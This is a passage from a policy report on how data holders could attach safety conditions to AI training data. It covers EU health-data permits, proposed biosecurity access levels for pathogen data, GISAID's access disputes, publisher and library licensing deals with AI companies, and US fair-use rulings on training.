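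An access body might be able to add such a requirement itself. Article 68 allows a permit to contain "any specific conditions", and the body must be satisfied that the applicant has reduced any security risks. If a model trained on genetic data could plausibly help someone cause harm, the body would have a good legal basis for requiring the developer to test it before downloading the weights. The basis is weaker for an ordinary diagnostic model, since the body must grant a permit to anyone who meets the criteria, and a developer could object that testing isn't one of them. If the condition were upheld, a developer that broke it might face a statutory fine, and the body could refuse to release the weights until it saw the test results.

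Otherwise, the Regulation leaves safety to other laws, mainly those on medical devices and the EU AI Act. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, argues that the AI Act treats almost all health and pharmaceutical applications as high-risk, which would subject them to requirements on the quality and origin of training data, bias and documentation. "Almost all" is probably too broad, because the AI Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A research model trained under an EHDS permit could therefore fall outside both the AI Act and medical device law.

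The EHDS could still help developers test their models on other hospitals' data, a step that UK LLC's export ban makes difficult. Article 53 explicitly allows access for testing and evaluation, and a developer could apply for records from several countries at once. The Commission can also provide a shared environment for data from more than one country.

### Timetable and preparation

The European Union adopted the Regulation in February 2025, but most of the rules on secondary use take effect much later.

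| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for member states to name their access bodies, and for the Commission to set application templates and security rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Rules on permits and sanctions start to apply |
| 26 March 2031 | Holders must also supply genetic, clinical trial and research cohort data, among other types |
| 26 March 2032 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on enforcement |
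| 26 March 2035 | Provisions for non-EU countries to join the cross-border network start to apply |

The enforcement guidelines could arrive three years after the first permits, and until then access bodies may treat similar violations very differently. The Commission must review parts of the Regulation, including the list of permitted purposes, by March 2033 and can propose amendments then.

Some of the rules and systems for running the EHDS already exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission set the operating rules for the EHDS's governing board in April 2026. In September the Commission consulted on a draft act for the cross-border network, which includes the IT tool for sharing enforcement decisions, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*. TEHDAS2's *Results by user group* lists 14 finished guidelines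 and specifications, none of them binding.

National preparations vary. Germany has put its data access office in its medicines agency, according to heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force*. HDAB-NL, the Dutch project to establish an access body, runs until December 2027. In February 2025 it submitted *D7.1*, its requirements and specifications for a secure processing environment.

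### Objections and replies

*The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, argues that the system could make Europe a global leader in health data and support AI development for decades. That depends on whether the data is good enough to train on. Stakeholders repeatedly raised this with TEHDAS2, asking why anyone would take part in a system that relies entirely on existing datasets. TMF's *EHDS* (2026), a set of questions and answers from a German medical research network, concedes that the Regulation creates no duty to curate data or make it ready for research. Publicly funded datasets must carry a quality label, but the label describes the data's quality without improving it.

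Companies worry about having to hand over trade secrets. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, warns them to manage the new sharing duties with extreme caution and to tell access bodies explicitly which information needs protection. Article 52 largely addresses this concern. An access body can make access depend on a contract between the holder and the developer, and must refuse access if it can't adequately control a serious risk to trade secrets. A drug company can therefore get contract terms that protect its commercial interests, but a hospital has no equivalent right to terms on the model's safety.

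Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but under Article 71 an opt-out applies only to permits that an access body grants afterwards. A developer with a ten-year permit could keep training on someone's records for years after that person opted out. The Regulation also doesn't require the developer to retrain a finished model without those records. The preamble justifies the opt-out as a balance between patients' autonomy and researchers' need for complete, representative data. Member states may let public health bodies, or organisations working for public authorities, use opted-out patients' records for important research. A company developing a model for itself can't use that exception.

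## Pathogen data: restricting access to limit dangerous models

Someone could use a model trained on detailed data about viruses to design a more dangerous virus. This differs from the concern about models trained on human genomes, which might reveal someone's diagnosis. In 2026 researchers proposed graded controls on access to detailed virus data. At the strictest levels, a developer might have to run safety tests before taking a trained model off a secure platform, which none of the health data rules requires.

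### Why a few datasets matter so much

Biological models train on data such as DNA sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that AI tools in biology will keep depending on large datasets.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry most about functional data, meaning experimental results that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. They reason that cells and organisms are so complicated that a model would struggle to predict this behaviour from genetic sequences alone. A model that had learned the link might propose harmful changes, but it might also help researchers prepare for new variants, so restricting the data could hinder that work.

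Computing power and code are now widely available, but functional data takes money and expertise to produce. Few laboratories have much of it, and a developer refused by one may have no good substitute. In principle, this gives those laboratories a lot of leverage. The same isn't true of plain virus sequences, which laboratories all over the world produce and public databases already hold.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

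Some developers already exclude viral data voluntarily. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says the team excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The technical paper, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports a narrower exclusion, covering viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

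The team then tested Evo 2 on the viruses left out of its training data. It was bad at predicting their genetic sequences. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, although it did about as well as leading protein models on human and bacterial proteins. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that cause human disease, the results were "effectively random". Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3, a generative model of proteins, also did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left out viral proteins.

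This is decent evidence that excluding data lowers a model's capability, at least until someone trains the model further. Brixi and colleagues warn that later training may restore some of the lost capability. Excluding data therefore protects people only while that data is hard to obtain, and most virus sequences are easy to obtain.

Not every developer excludes human pathogens from training data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents two models trained on data that included them. Its developers considered the risk much lower than with Evo because their models produce numerical summaries for analysis and aren't designed to write new sequences. They may be right, but they made that judgement themselves. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the researchers behind the proposed controls, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have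 no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky and have to guess.

### The five biosecurity data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose replacing this guesswork with five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. Each level covers data that could plausibly give a model a particular kind of ability.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | What access would involve |
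|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity, hardware security keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, and work in a trusted research environment |
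| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, and work in a trusted research environment with further monitoring |

The exclusion experiments mostly support BDL-1, the lightest level of control, because they removed sequences and protein data. The case for controlling functional data more strictly depends more on the argument about biological complexity. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary, acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise far enough from such data. They also want systematic tests that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect.

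At the top two levels, researchers would sign a data access agreement limiting them to public-interest projects and forbidding malicious or unduly dangerous aims. The output check would cover dangerous biological content as well as private information. The platform could also specify three things about the model:

- uses of the data that it prohibits
- safety evaluations that the developer must perform before extracting the model
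- safeguards that the developer must agree to use when deploying it

The second and third are safety duties, and they are the least developed part of the proposal, which doesn't specify the tests, what result would count as a failure, or who would judge it. Elsewhere Bloomfield and colleagues write that platforms should bar the export of raw weights trained on high-hazard content, so the tests are presumably for models trained on less sensitive data or exported in some other form. If a developer did publish its weights, the agreed safeguards would not bind the people who downloaded the weights, just as the hospital's contract did not bind the insurer.

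Some of the technology isn't ready either. Watermarks in biological data are hard to preserve when the data is edited, and nobody has found a durable way to let researchers work on sensitive data without seeing it. Existing trusted research environments haven't hosted AI training at the largest scale, and building one that can would be expensive. The proposal asks Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

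### Who would decide

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write classification rules specific enough that scientists rarely have to argue about them. A lead researcher would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and researchers could appeal to an independent body.

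Much of this is a reaction to NIH's controls on human genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that NIH's access committees can take months, that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They also object that many US research rules apply only to institutions with government grants, and they want their own rules to cover private companies too. This would in effect be regulation, carried out partly through access agreements, and a laboratory couldn't waive the terms to attract a developer.

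The rules would cover only newly created data. That avoids a hopeless attempt to recall sequences that people have already copied, but any benefit would arrive gradually, as new experiments produce data better than what is already public. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or developers could get equivalent data from laboratories abroad.

Support for the five levels is easy to overstate. The idea came out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had agreed precautions for genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*). More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. Axios reported that they had endorsed "a framework", but Rozenshtein and colleagues claim only the general endorsement and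 present the five levels as their own contribution.

No funder or government appears to have adopted the levels by early December 2026. In May, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) still called for a new framework for managed access to biological data. In August, a Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), included a set of recommendations on biological data governance. The White House has also announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. This could make the government a powerful holder of data, but also one that wants the data used quickly.

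In July the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for the life sciences research it considers most dangerous. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy restricts dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful) and certain international research. This may reduce how much hazardous data laboratories produce, but it doesn't control who may train a model on existing results.

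### GISAID's agreement

GISAID, a large collection of virus data, has had a binding access agreement for years. It began with influenza and became the main database for the virus that causes Covid-19. According to *Data, disease and diplomacy*, its founder, Peter Bogner, had the agreement drafted from late 2006 with help from lawyers he knew from broadcasting. The aim was to reassure laboratories that feared losing control of their data if they shared it. By the end of January 2026, the database held 17.6 million sequences of the Covid-19 virus. GISAID (2026) reports that the average country shares 90% of its sequences only there.

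GISAID users must prove their identity and accept the terms before they get a login. According to the summary on the registration page, they must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and collaborate "where appropriate" with the laboratory that obtained the specimens. They may not share the data with anyone who isn't registered or put restrictions on it, for example by including a sequence in a patent application.

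None of these terms concerns what a model can do. *Interaction of Scientific Knowledge and Implementation of the Multilateral Environment Agreements* notes that registered users may use the data for any purpose, so one of them could probably train a dangerous model on it without breaking the agreement. Publishing the model might break it, however, because the agreement's definition of data, at least for the influenza database, includes "derivatives", a word that NIH stretched to cover models trained on human genomes. GISAID could try the same argument against anyone who releases weights to people who haven't registered.

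### Suspensions and complaints

GISAID enforces its terms much more visibly than the health data bodies. In March 2023 it suspended scientists who had analysed sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many early Covid-19 cases. In an email, GISAID (2023) said that data generators affiliated with China's disease control agency had complained, and that the suspensions were temporary while it investigated. GISAID later told Science Chronicle (2025) that it had warned the scientists that publishing would violate the agreement, and that most of them hadn't replied to its request for comment.

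The next dispute was over data feeds, which GISAID had given some users during the pandemic to run public dashboards. In October 2025 GISAID stopped the feed to Nextstrain, a widely used tool for tracking how viruses evolve. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* calls the move unexpected and reports that critics accuse GISAID of capriciously blocking users. The piece groups this with the loss of two other services, CoV-Spectrum and outbreak.info, but Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) dates the end of support for outbreak.info to January 2025.

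Complaints about access predate both disputes. *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) describes a developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who asked in December 2020 for a feed to display mutations on a public genome browser.

In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID defends terminating four feeds after audits. It accuses one user of giving login details to others, and another of running a dashboard that let anyone anonymously download data on 17 million viruses. If the accusations are true, both users seriously breached the rule against sharing data with unregistered people.

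The other two cases look weaker. GISAID ended one feed because the developer often left a dashboard out of date, and its Compliance Board rejected the developer's appeal. It ended Nextstrain's feed mainly because few people were downloading the regional data packages that the feed supported. Nextstrain (2025) says this is irrelevant because the feed's main purpose was a public dashboard, which had more than 36,000 visitors between March and September 2025. GISAID also wrote, in correspondence it later published with names removed (GISAID, 2026), that it had authorised the feed only for the packages. If that is right, Nextstrain broke a use restriction, though it's hard to see how the dashboard harmed the laboratories that supplied the sequences.

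Responding to the charge of arbitrariness, GISAID says that it treats everyone equally and that all four users kept their ordinary access. It also says that it offered to prepare the data for Nextstrain's analyses itself, and that Nextstrain accepted but never followed up. Nextstrain and members of the other affected projects dispute this account in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026). The published letters come from one side of the dispute, so they can't settle it.

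GISAID's experience shows that a data holder can enforce terms quickly without a court, provided that users continue to need new data and can't get most of it elsewhere. It also shows why Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter. GISAID wrote the agreement, carried out the audits, imposed the penalties and referred an appeal to its own board. Terms such as "where appropriate" give GISAID a lot of discretion, and users who lose a dispute have little reason to trust the result.

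### The case for keeping the data open

Before the pandemic, most laboratories shared pathogen genomes through a group of public databases that allow free and unrestricted use. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* credits this openness with helping companies develop tests and vaccines, and with enabling several important collections of analysed data. It adds that open sharing works only if laboratories are comfortable uploading their data.

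*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise praises the proposed levels, considers how they would have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Many of those studies produced functional data that would fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

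Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The blog post objects that a panel would have had to grant this exception in January 2020, before anyone knew how large the outbreak would become, and that even a short delay could have slowed vaccine development.

A rule that opened the data automatically when a new human disease appeared, unless the board objected, would mostly solve the problem of delay. But nobody can recall the data once the outbreak is over, so some of the most sensitive data about a pandemic virus would remain public permanently. Opening the data is probably still the right choice in a pandemic, because the virus is already spreading and people need vaccines immediately, but this is much less clear for a small outbreak that soon ends.

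Openness also helps outsiders judge models. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that when a dataset is inaccessible, people outside the project are unsure what a model trained on it can do. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the platform to record which data each model used and to give independent evaluators access.

In response to the broader objection, Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should still get the data, but that laboratories shouldn't post it where nobody can track who downloads it. For BDL-1, that would mean little more than managed access with a record of downloads, which is less than GISAID already requires for an influenza sequence. The burden would be heavier for researchers who need functional data from human viruses, and they include many of the people working on vaccines.

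## Publishers' contracts with AI companies

Publishers that license their archives to AI companies mostly negotiate over money and copying. No publicly known deal requires a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities. Two deals come closer than the rest. Reddit bans several harmful uses of its users' posts, and OpenAI made public commitments on harmful content when it licensed Disney's characters.

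Hardly anyone outside the companies can read these contracts. News Corp and Meta confirmed the deal they signed in 2026 but would not share its terms, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* quotes Traube, a lawyer who looked for the Disney licence and couldn't find it. Most of the public information about these contracts comes from press reports, notices to authors and one securities filing.

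### What the companies bought

A news publisher can sell an AI company two permissions. One lets the company train models on articles. The other, for retrieval, lets a chatbot look up an article when someone asks a question and show a summary or an extract. Amazon bought both from the New York Times in 2025. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) reports that the deal also covers the newspaper's cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic. Amazon pays at least $20 million a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

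Meta's deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, is worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years. It lets Meta retrieve new stories and train on other material, such as archives (Roush 2026, *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*). News Corp also has a five-year contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million.

Licensing content for retrieval gives a publisher more lasting leverage over a developer than licensing it for training. If the publisher cuts off its news feed, the chatbot's answers soon go out of date, but the publisher can't take back what a model has already learned from its archive. A publisher that wanted safety terms would therefore do better to make access to the feed conditional on them.

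The best-documented book deal is HarperCollins's, because the publisher had to ask each author for permission. In 2024 it offered authors of selected older nonfiction titles $2,500 per book for a three-year licence, half of the $5,000 that the AI company would pay. HarperCollins did not name the company, but The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identifies it as Microsoft. Less is known about academic publishers' deals. Authors Guild (2024) reports that Taylor & Francis signed a $10 million deal with Microsoft, with further payments over three years, and that Wiley earned $23 million and $21 million from its first two projects. The Guild, which represents American writers, objected that publishers had made such deals without consulting their authors.

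Reddit told investors before its 2024 stock market listing that it had data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. 404 Media wrote that Google was reportedly paying $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit posts.

Disney licensed about 200 characters to OpenAI, mainly so people could put them in videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The agreement did not let OpenAI train on Disney's works, according to a Variety report cited in Piracy Monitor's *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI was to pay in warrants (rights to buy its shares) and that the companies began winding down the deal in March 2026.

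In the table, a dash marks a term that these published accounts leave out, usually because the companies have not disclosed it.

| Term | New York Times and Amazon | HarperCollins and Microsoft | Reddit and Google | Disney and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At least $20 million a year | $5,000 per book | $60 million a year | Share warrants, no cash fee |
| Length | – | Three years | Probably two to three years | Three years, but ended early |
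| Permitted use | Training, summaries and short excerpts | Training | Training | Generating videos, but no training |
| Limit on verbatim output | Excerpts must be short, but no figure is public | 200 consecutive words, or 5% of a book per session | – | Does not apply |
| Attribution | – | Not among the reported terms | – | – |
| Security rules | – | – | – | – |
| Deletion at the end | – | Use in training must stop, but deletion is undisclosed | – | – |
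| Audit right | – | – | – | – |

Some of these contracts may well contain security rules and audit rights, which are ordinary commercial terms. But the companies and authors' groups mention neither in their published descriptions of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a publisher could inspect a developer's systems.

### HarperCollins's guardrails

Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) lists four "guardrails" that the AI company accepted:

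- The model may output no more than 200 consecutive words of a book, or 5% of its text across a user's session.
- The company must forbid its commercial users to attempt to infringe copyright in the books, and must monitor for infringement.
- The company must not scrape an agreed list of pirate websites.
- The company must promptly deal with any copyright breach that someone reports to it.

These terms cover more than how the company stores the books. The output limit applies to the finished model. The promise about pirate sites covers data that HarperCollins isn't supplying, so a licence for one dataset can evidently restrict what a developer does elsewhere.

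The duties to monitor users and respond to reports are even more relevant to safety. An almost identical clause could require the developer to forbid dangerous misuse, watch for it and act on reports. If the account is right, a large developer has already accepted such duties in a data licence, though only to protect copyright.

The output limit could still let someone assemble a whole book over several sessions. For an 80,000-word book, 5% is 4,000 words, or 20 passages of 200 words, so a person who got a different 4,000 words each time would need 20 sessions. The Australian Society of Authors asks how the guardrails would prevent this, and notes that they don't protect an author's right to attribution.

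A publisher can check whether a chatbot exceeds the limit on quoting a book by asking it for passages and counting the words, without seeing the developer's logs. This makes a breach much easier to detect than a skipped safety test. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* calls output limits and similar conditions crucial because they stop an AI system from producing text that damages the book's value.

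### What remains when a licence ends

When HarperCollins's three-year licence ends, the AI company must renew it or stop using the books to train, fine-tune or test models. But the society doubts that the company could remove what its model has already learned. It asks why a developer would pay to renew if each new model builds on the last. Without a renewal, the $2,500 may be all an author receives.

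Video licences explicitly let developers keep their trained models after the licence ends. Protege, a company that brokers video for AI training, says developers first asked for permanent licences, but media owners refused. Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI* describes a compromise in which developers get the data for a limited period but keep the models they have already trained on it. Most payments were flat fees made up front. NIH's rule for models trained on human genomes is much stricter, because it requires researchers to give up the model itself.

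A template data agreement from Microsoft restricts the data to training a particular model and normally requires the recipient to delete the data when the agreement ends. It also requires the recipient to publish the trained model under an open-source licence. That requirement may suit a public research project, but it is the opposite of a release restriction and would leave the data provider with no control over who uses the model.

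If a developer can keep offering a model after the data licence ends, the safety duties have to continue too. Under a contract that required incident reports only during a three-year term, the developer could stop reporting while people were still using the model. The publisher could extend the duty for as long as the developer offers the model, but once the licence ended, it would have no further payments or deliveries of data to withhold unless the developer wanted new material.

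### Terms that protect other people

Reddit's rules contain the clearest restrictions on uses that could harm third parties. In May 2024 it published a policy for companies that use its public content. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that businesses must agree not to build profiles of users for background checks, keep posts that users have deleted or train AI that is used to generate spam. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* also lists bans on facial recognition, government surveillance and harassment. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said that companies paying for the data could not try to identify users or use the data to target advertising (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

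These bans mostly protect the people who wrote the posts, who are not parties to Reddit's contracts with AI companies. They are therefore an example of a data holder restricting uses that would harm someone else. Reddit also has a commercial reason for them, since people who fear surveillance may stop posting. A separate ban on licensees building a competitor protects only Reddit.

The spam clause is the most interesting because it concerns the trained model. But it is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which anyone can ask to write spam. Under a literal reading, a developer could break the clause whenever a customer asked for spam. Reddit more likely meant models built for spam. The clause would then leave large developers free to sell general models with whatever safeguards they choose.

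Google's deal predates the policy by several months. Huffman spoke as if the rules bind everyone who pays, but the contracts are secret and could contain different wording or exceptions.

Disney's deal with OpenAI came closest to imposing a safety duty. Disney announced that OpenAI had committed to "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls across the service". Both companies also said they were committed to controls against illegal or harmful content. These controls would have protected people who had nothing to do with Disney, because they applied to the whole service, not only to videos of Disney's characters.

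But the announcement named no test, deadline or penalty for failure. It also described OpenAI as "continuing its industry leadership", which suggests that the company was promising to keep doing what it already did. The contract may have been stricter, though Traube assumed that it imposed only very light limits. OpenAI closed Sora before anyone could see whether Disney would enforce the commitments. The licence also allowed OpenAI only to depict Disney's characters, not to train on its works.

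The secret contracts might still contain safety duties. HarperCollins and Disney both publicised the protections they had won, so a publisher that had obtained independent safety testing would have some reason to mention it. The lack of such an announcement is only weak evidence that no publisher has done so, because the developer might have insisted on confidentiality to stop other publishers from asking for the same thing.

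### Why a publisher might not ask

Competition between sellers is probably the main reason. The experiment by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues suggested that news publishers are easy to replace, so a newspaper that demands costly tests may lose the deal to one that doesn't. Image libraries face this problem too. They have signed multi-year training deals, but Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that other companies now create synthetic images to sell as training data.

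Publishers also want the money, which makes it harder for them to insist on safety terms. Much of the public argument over HarperCollins's deal was about the equal split, which both authors' groups thought gave the publisher too much. Reddit needed the licensing money less. In the first quarter of 2024, advertising brought in 92% of its revenue, and Huffman said that data licensing "doesn't make or break Reddit". A data holder that can afford to lose a sale can insist on its terms, although Reddit used that freedom mainly to protect its users and its business.

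Another difficulty is that a publisher's lawyers can recognise infringement but are unlikely to know whether an AI developer has properly tested a model's ability to answer questions about biological weapons. The publisher could pay an outside specialist, but the cost would be hard to justify for a licence worth a few million dollars.

Authors' groups also have a legal goal. Publishers Weekly (2024) quotes an authors' representative who wants AI use to be licensed rather than treated as fair use. The growing number of ordinary paid licences supports the argument that developers can and should buy permission. Unusual safety terms might slow those deals, so even a publisher worried about AI could reasonably leave such terms out.

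These early contracts may influence later ones. The Bookseller predicted that other publishers would follow HarperCollins's pattern, as they often do after an early move. According to Publishers Weekly, HarperCollins agreed that its deal was a one-off that set no precedent. Other publishers can still copy the deal's 200-word limit, but they have no comparable safety clause to copy.

### Libraries that want control

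Libraries often care less about price. When OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library insisted that anything it digitised would be open to everyone (Fortune, 2025). Open access serves readers well and prevents one company from getting exclusive access to the collection. But it also rules out safety terms, because a developer that dislikes the terms can use the open copies.

OpenAI has also funded a digitisation project at Oxford University's Bodleian Libraries since 2025, as part of a five-year partnership. Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes the project as research into digitising collections at scale and using AI to improve catalogue records. According to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), The Guardian later obtained internal documents showing that the digitised material had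 gone into OpenAI's training set.

American librarians had already proposed, in their *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), that libraries and archives negotiate digitisation and AI training as separate agreements. The statement covers only unique collections, such as manuscripts and archives. According to WashU Libraries, it grew out of a meeting of representatives from more than 42 institutions.

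Under the statement, a developer must specify whether it wants the material for retrieval, fine-tuning, general training or evaluation. Libraries should prefer retrieval, because the material stays under their control and they can remove it later. They should refuse broad commercial training by default, on the grounds that a model absorbs the material irreversibly and its source can no longer be traced. Libraries may still approve any request, and the commitment lasts 12 months from April 2026 unless they renew it.

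The statement is about provenance and control, and does not require model testing. It could still help with safety, because a library that asks what a developer plans to do can ask about risks at the same time.

Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* argues against libraries controlling what people do with their collections. It compares such control to a librarian ordering a reader to forget what an item taught them if the library later disapproves. The comparison works well for published books, but the AI Statement of Shared Practice leaves those out. The comparison is weaker for private papers because, as University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* argues, their donors could not have foreseen AI training. A safety test also wouldn't tell anyone what to think, but it would make the library responsible for judging how knowledge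 is used, which many librarians would dislike.

### Collective licensing and competition law

A collective licence covers works by many owners through one organisation. Musicians have used this arrangement for decades, because a radio station can't negotiate with every songwriter. If publishers licensed through one body, a developer could not so easily replace one publisher with another, and the body could employ technical staff whom no single publisher could afford.

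The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses works on behalf of publishers, has drawn up plans for rightsholders to license their content collectively for AI systems. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times (2025) asked the court to keep sealed a memo from the Center on the subject. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list that the trade group was still updating in October 2026, now includes collective licences alongside individual deals.

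Competitors that negotiate together risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids them to agree on prices or jointly refuse to deal with a customer. The librarians' statement is written to avoid this. Participants share information about the kinds of requests they receive but keep prices out of their ledger, and the statement says it is not an agreement to refuse anyone or to set licensing terms. These precautions reduce the legal risk, but they also remove most of the bargaining power a collective could have.

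In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a single licence covering thousands of composers' songs did not automatically violate antitrust law, even though it set one price for all of them. The licence saved many separate negotiations, and composers could still license their songs directly. A similar collective licence for AI developers would have a reasonable defence, particularly if developers could still negotiate with each publisher separately. But developers could then avoid the collective's safety terms by licensing from publishers that don't ask for them.

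Publishers could close this gap by agreeing to license nobody who refuses testing, but this would be far riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors justify such a ban by claiming that competition is dangerous. A court might be more lenient towards a joint demand for safety tests, since it isn't a ban on price competition, but a good purpose might not protect the publishers. The safe harbour that Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask regulators for would help, and regulators could limit it to safety terms, excluding prices.

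### Who can afford the terms

The costs of licences and safety tests favour large developers. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, a three-year licence for 100,000 books would cost $500 million, which a company the size of Google could afford but a start-up could not. A safety test costs roughly the same however many customers a model has, so a $1 million test would take 20% of a company's annual revenue if it earned $5 million, but 0.1% if it earned $1 billion.

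If forty publishers each demanded a different $1 million test, a developer would pay $40 million. It would pay only once if they all accepted the same independent report, which is a good argument for a standard clause even without collective bargaining over price. Publishers could also waive the test for models below a certain level of capability. Some small models may still be dangerous, especially in biology, but training on newspapers and novels is unlikely to be what makes them so.

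The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* warns that big licensing deals could reduce media diversity by squeezing out publishers that aren't part of the negotiations. A collective open to small publishers would help them if large developers joined it instead of dealing only with the biggest publishers.

Developers of any size can also refuse the licence and train on copies they obtain elsewhere, which some US judges have accepted as fair use. This option becomes more attractive as a publisher asks for more.

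## Terms posted on public websites, and training without a licence

A developer has little reason to accept a safety term for data it can lawfully use without a licence. Hospitals can refuse to hand over their scans, but a newspaper or forum on the open web has already made its pages public. It can stop a developer from training on them only if copyright law requires permission, or if the site's posted terms bind the developer as a contract. American courts have settled neither question. EU law gives copyright owners a clearer way to refuse, but they still have to find out whether developers comply.

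### Fair use in American courts

US copyright law has no specific rule on AI training, so judges apply the general doctrine of fair use. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A developer has a stronger case if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), authors sued Anthropic for training its model Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, found the training highly transformative and ruled that it was fair use. He also found that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan millions of print books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library, which he ruled was not fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books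 for users, so he did not rule on that issue.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against 13 authors, who had offered almost no evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He said unlicensed training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria's ruling binds only the 13 authors and left open their claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

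The judges agreed, however, that lost training fees don't count as harm to the market. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a licence, so counting the fee would assume that the training wasn't fair use. On this reasoning, a publisher can't defeat a fair use defence just by showing that it sells training licences, whatever safety terms they include.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. At the maximum statutory damages of $150,000 per work, it could have owed more than $70 billion. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. It doesn't license future training. Some authors opted out and are suing separately. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic considers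 their claims too late.

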